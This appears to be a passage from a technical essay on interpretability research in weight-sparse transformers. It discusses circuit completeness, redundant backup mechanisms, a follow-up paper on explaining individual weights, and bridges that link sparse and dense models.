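The evidence on redundancy is weaker because it comes only from the complement test. Knocking out a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance on the task. Sparse training plausibly discourages backups, since a second copy of a mechanism uses up scarce weights. But the same drop would occur if backups existed and shared their early steps with the circuit.

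Small circuits make it feasible to test completeness exhaustively. A circuit of 12 nodes has only 4,096 subsets, so a researcher could measure the incompleteness score for every subset K instead of searching for one with a high score. If the scores stayed low across many tasks, sparse training would also have eased the conflict between completeness and size.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Its tests include a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M as a dense comparison. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Explaining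 weights individually could help with dormant backups, because a weight that does nothing on IOI may have a clear function on other text. An explanation of the weight would cover that function, whereas a circuit for IOI alone must either omit the weight or include it for what it would do after a knockout.

Sparse models also aren't the ones people use. The 2025 study therefore trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps ("bridges") that translate between their activations. It trains them so that a model mixing layers from both still predicts text well. A researcher could then find a small circuit in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the dense one. Even a perfect translation wouldn't guarantee that the dense model's circuit is complete, because the dense model may have backups that the sparse one lacks.
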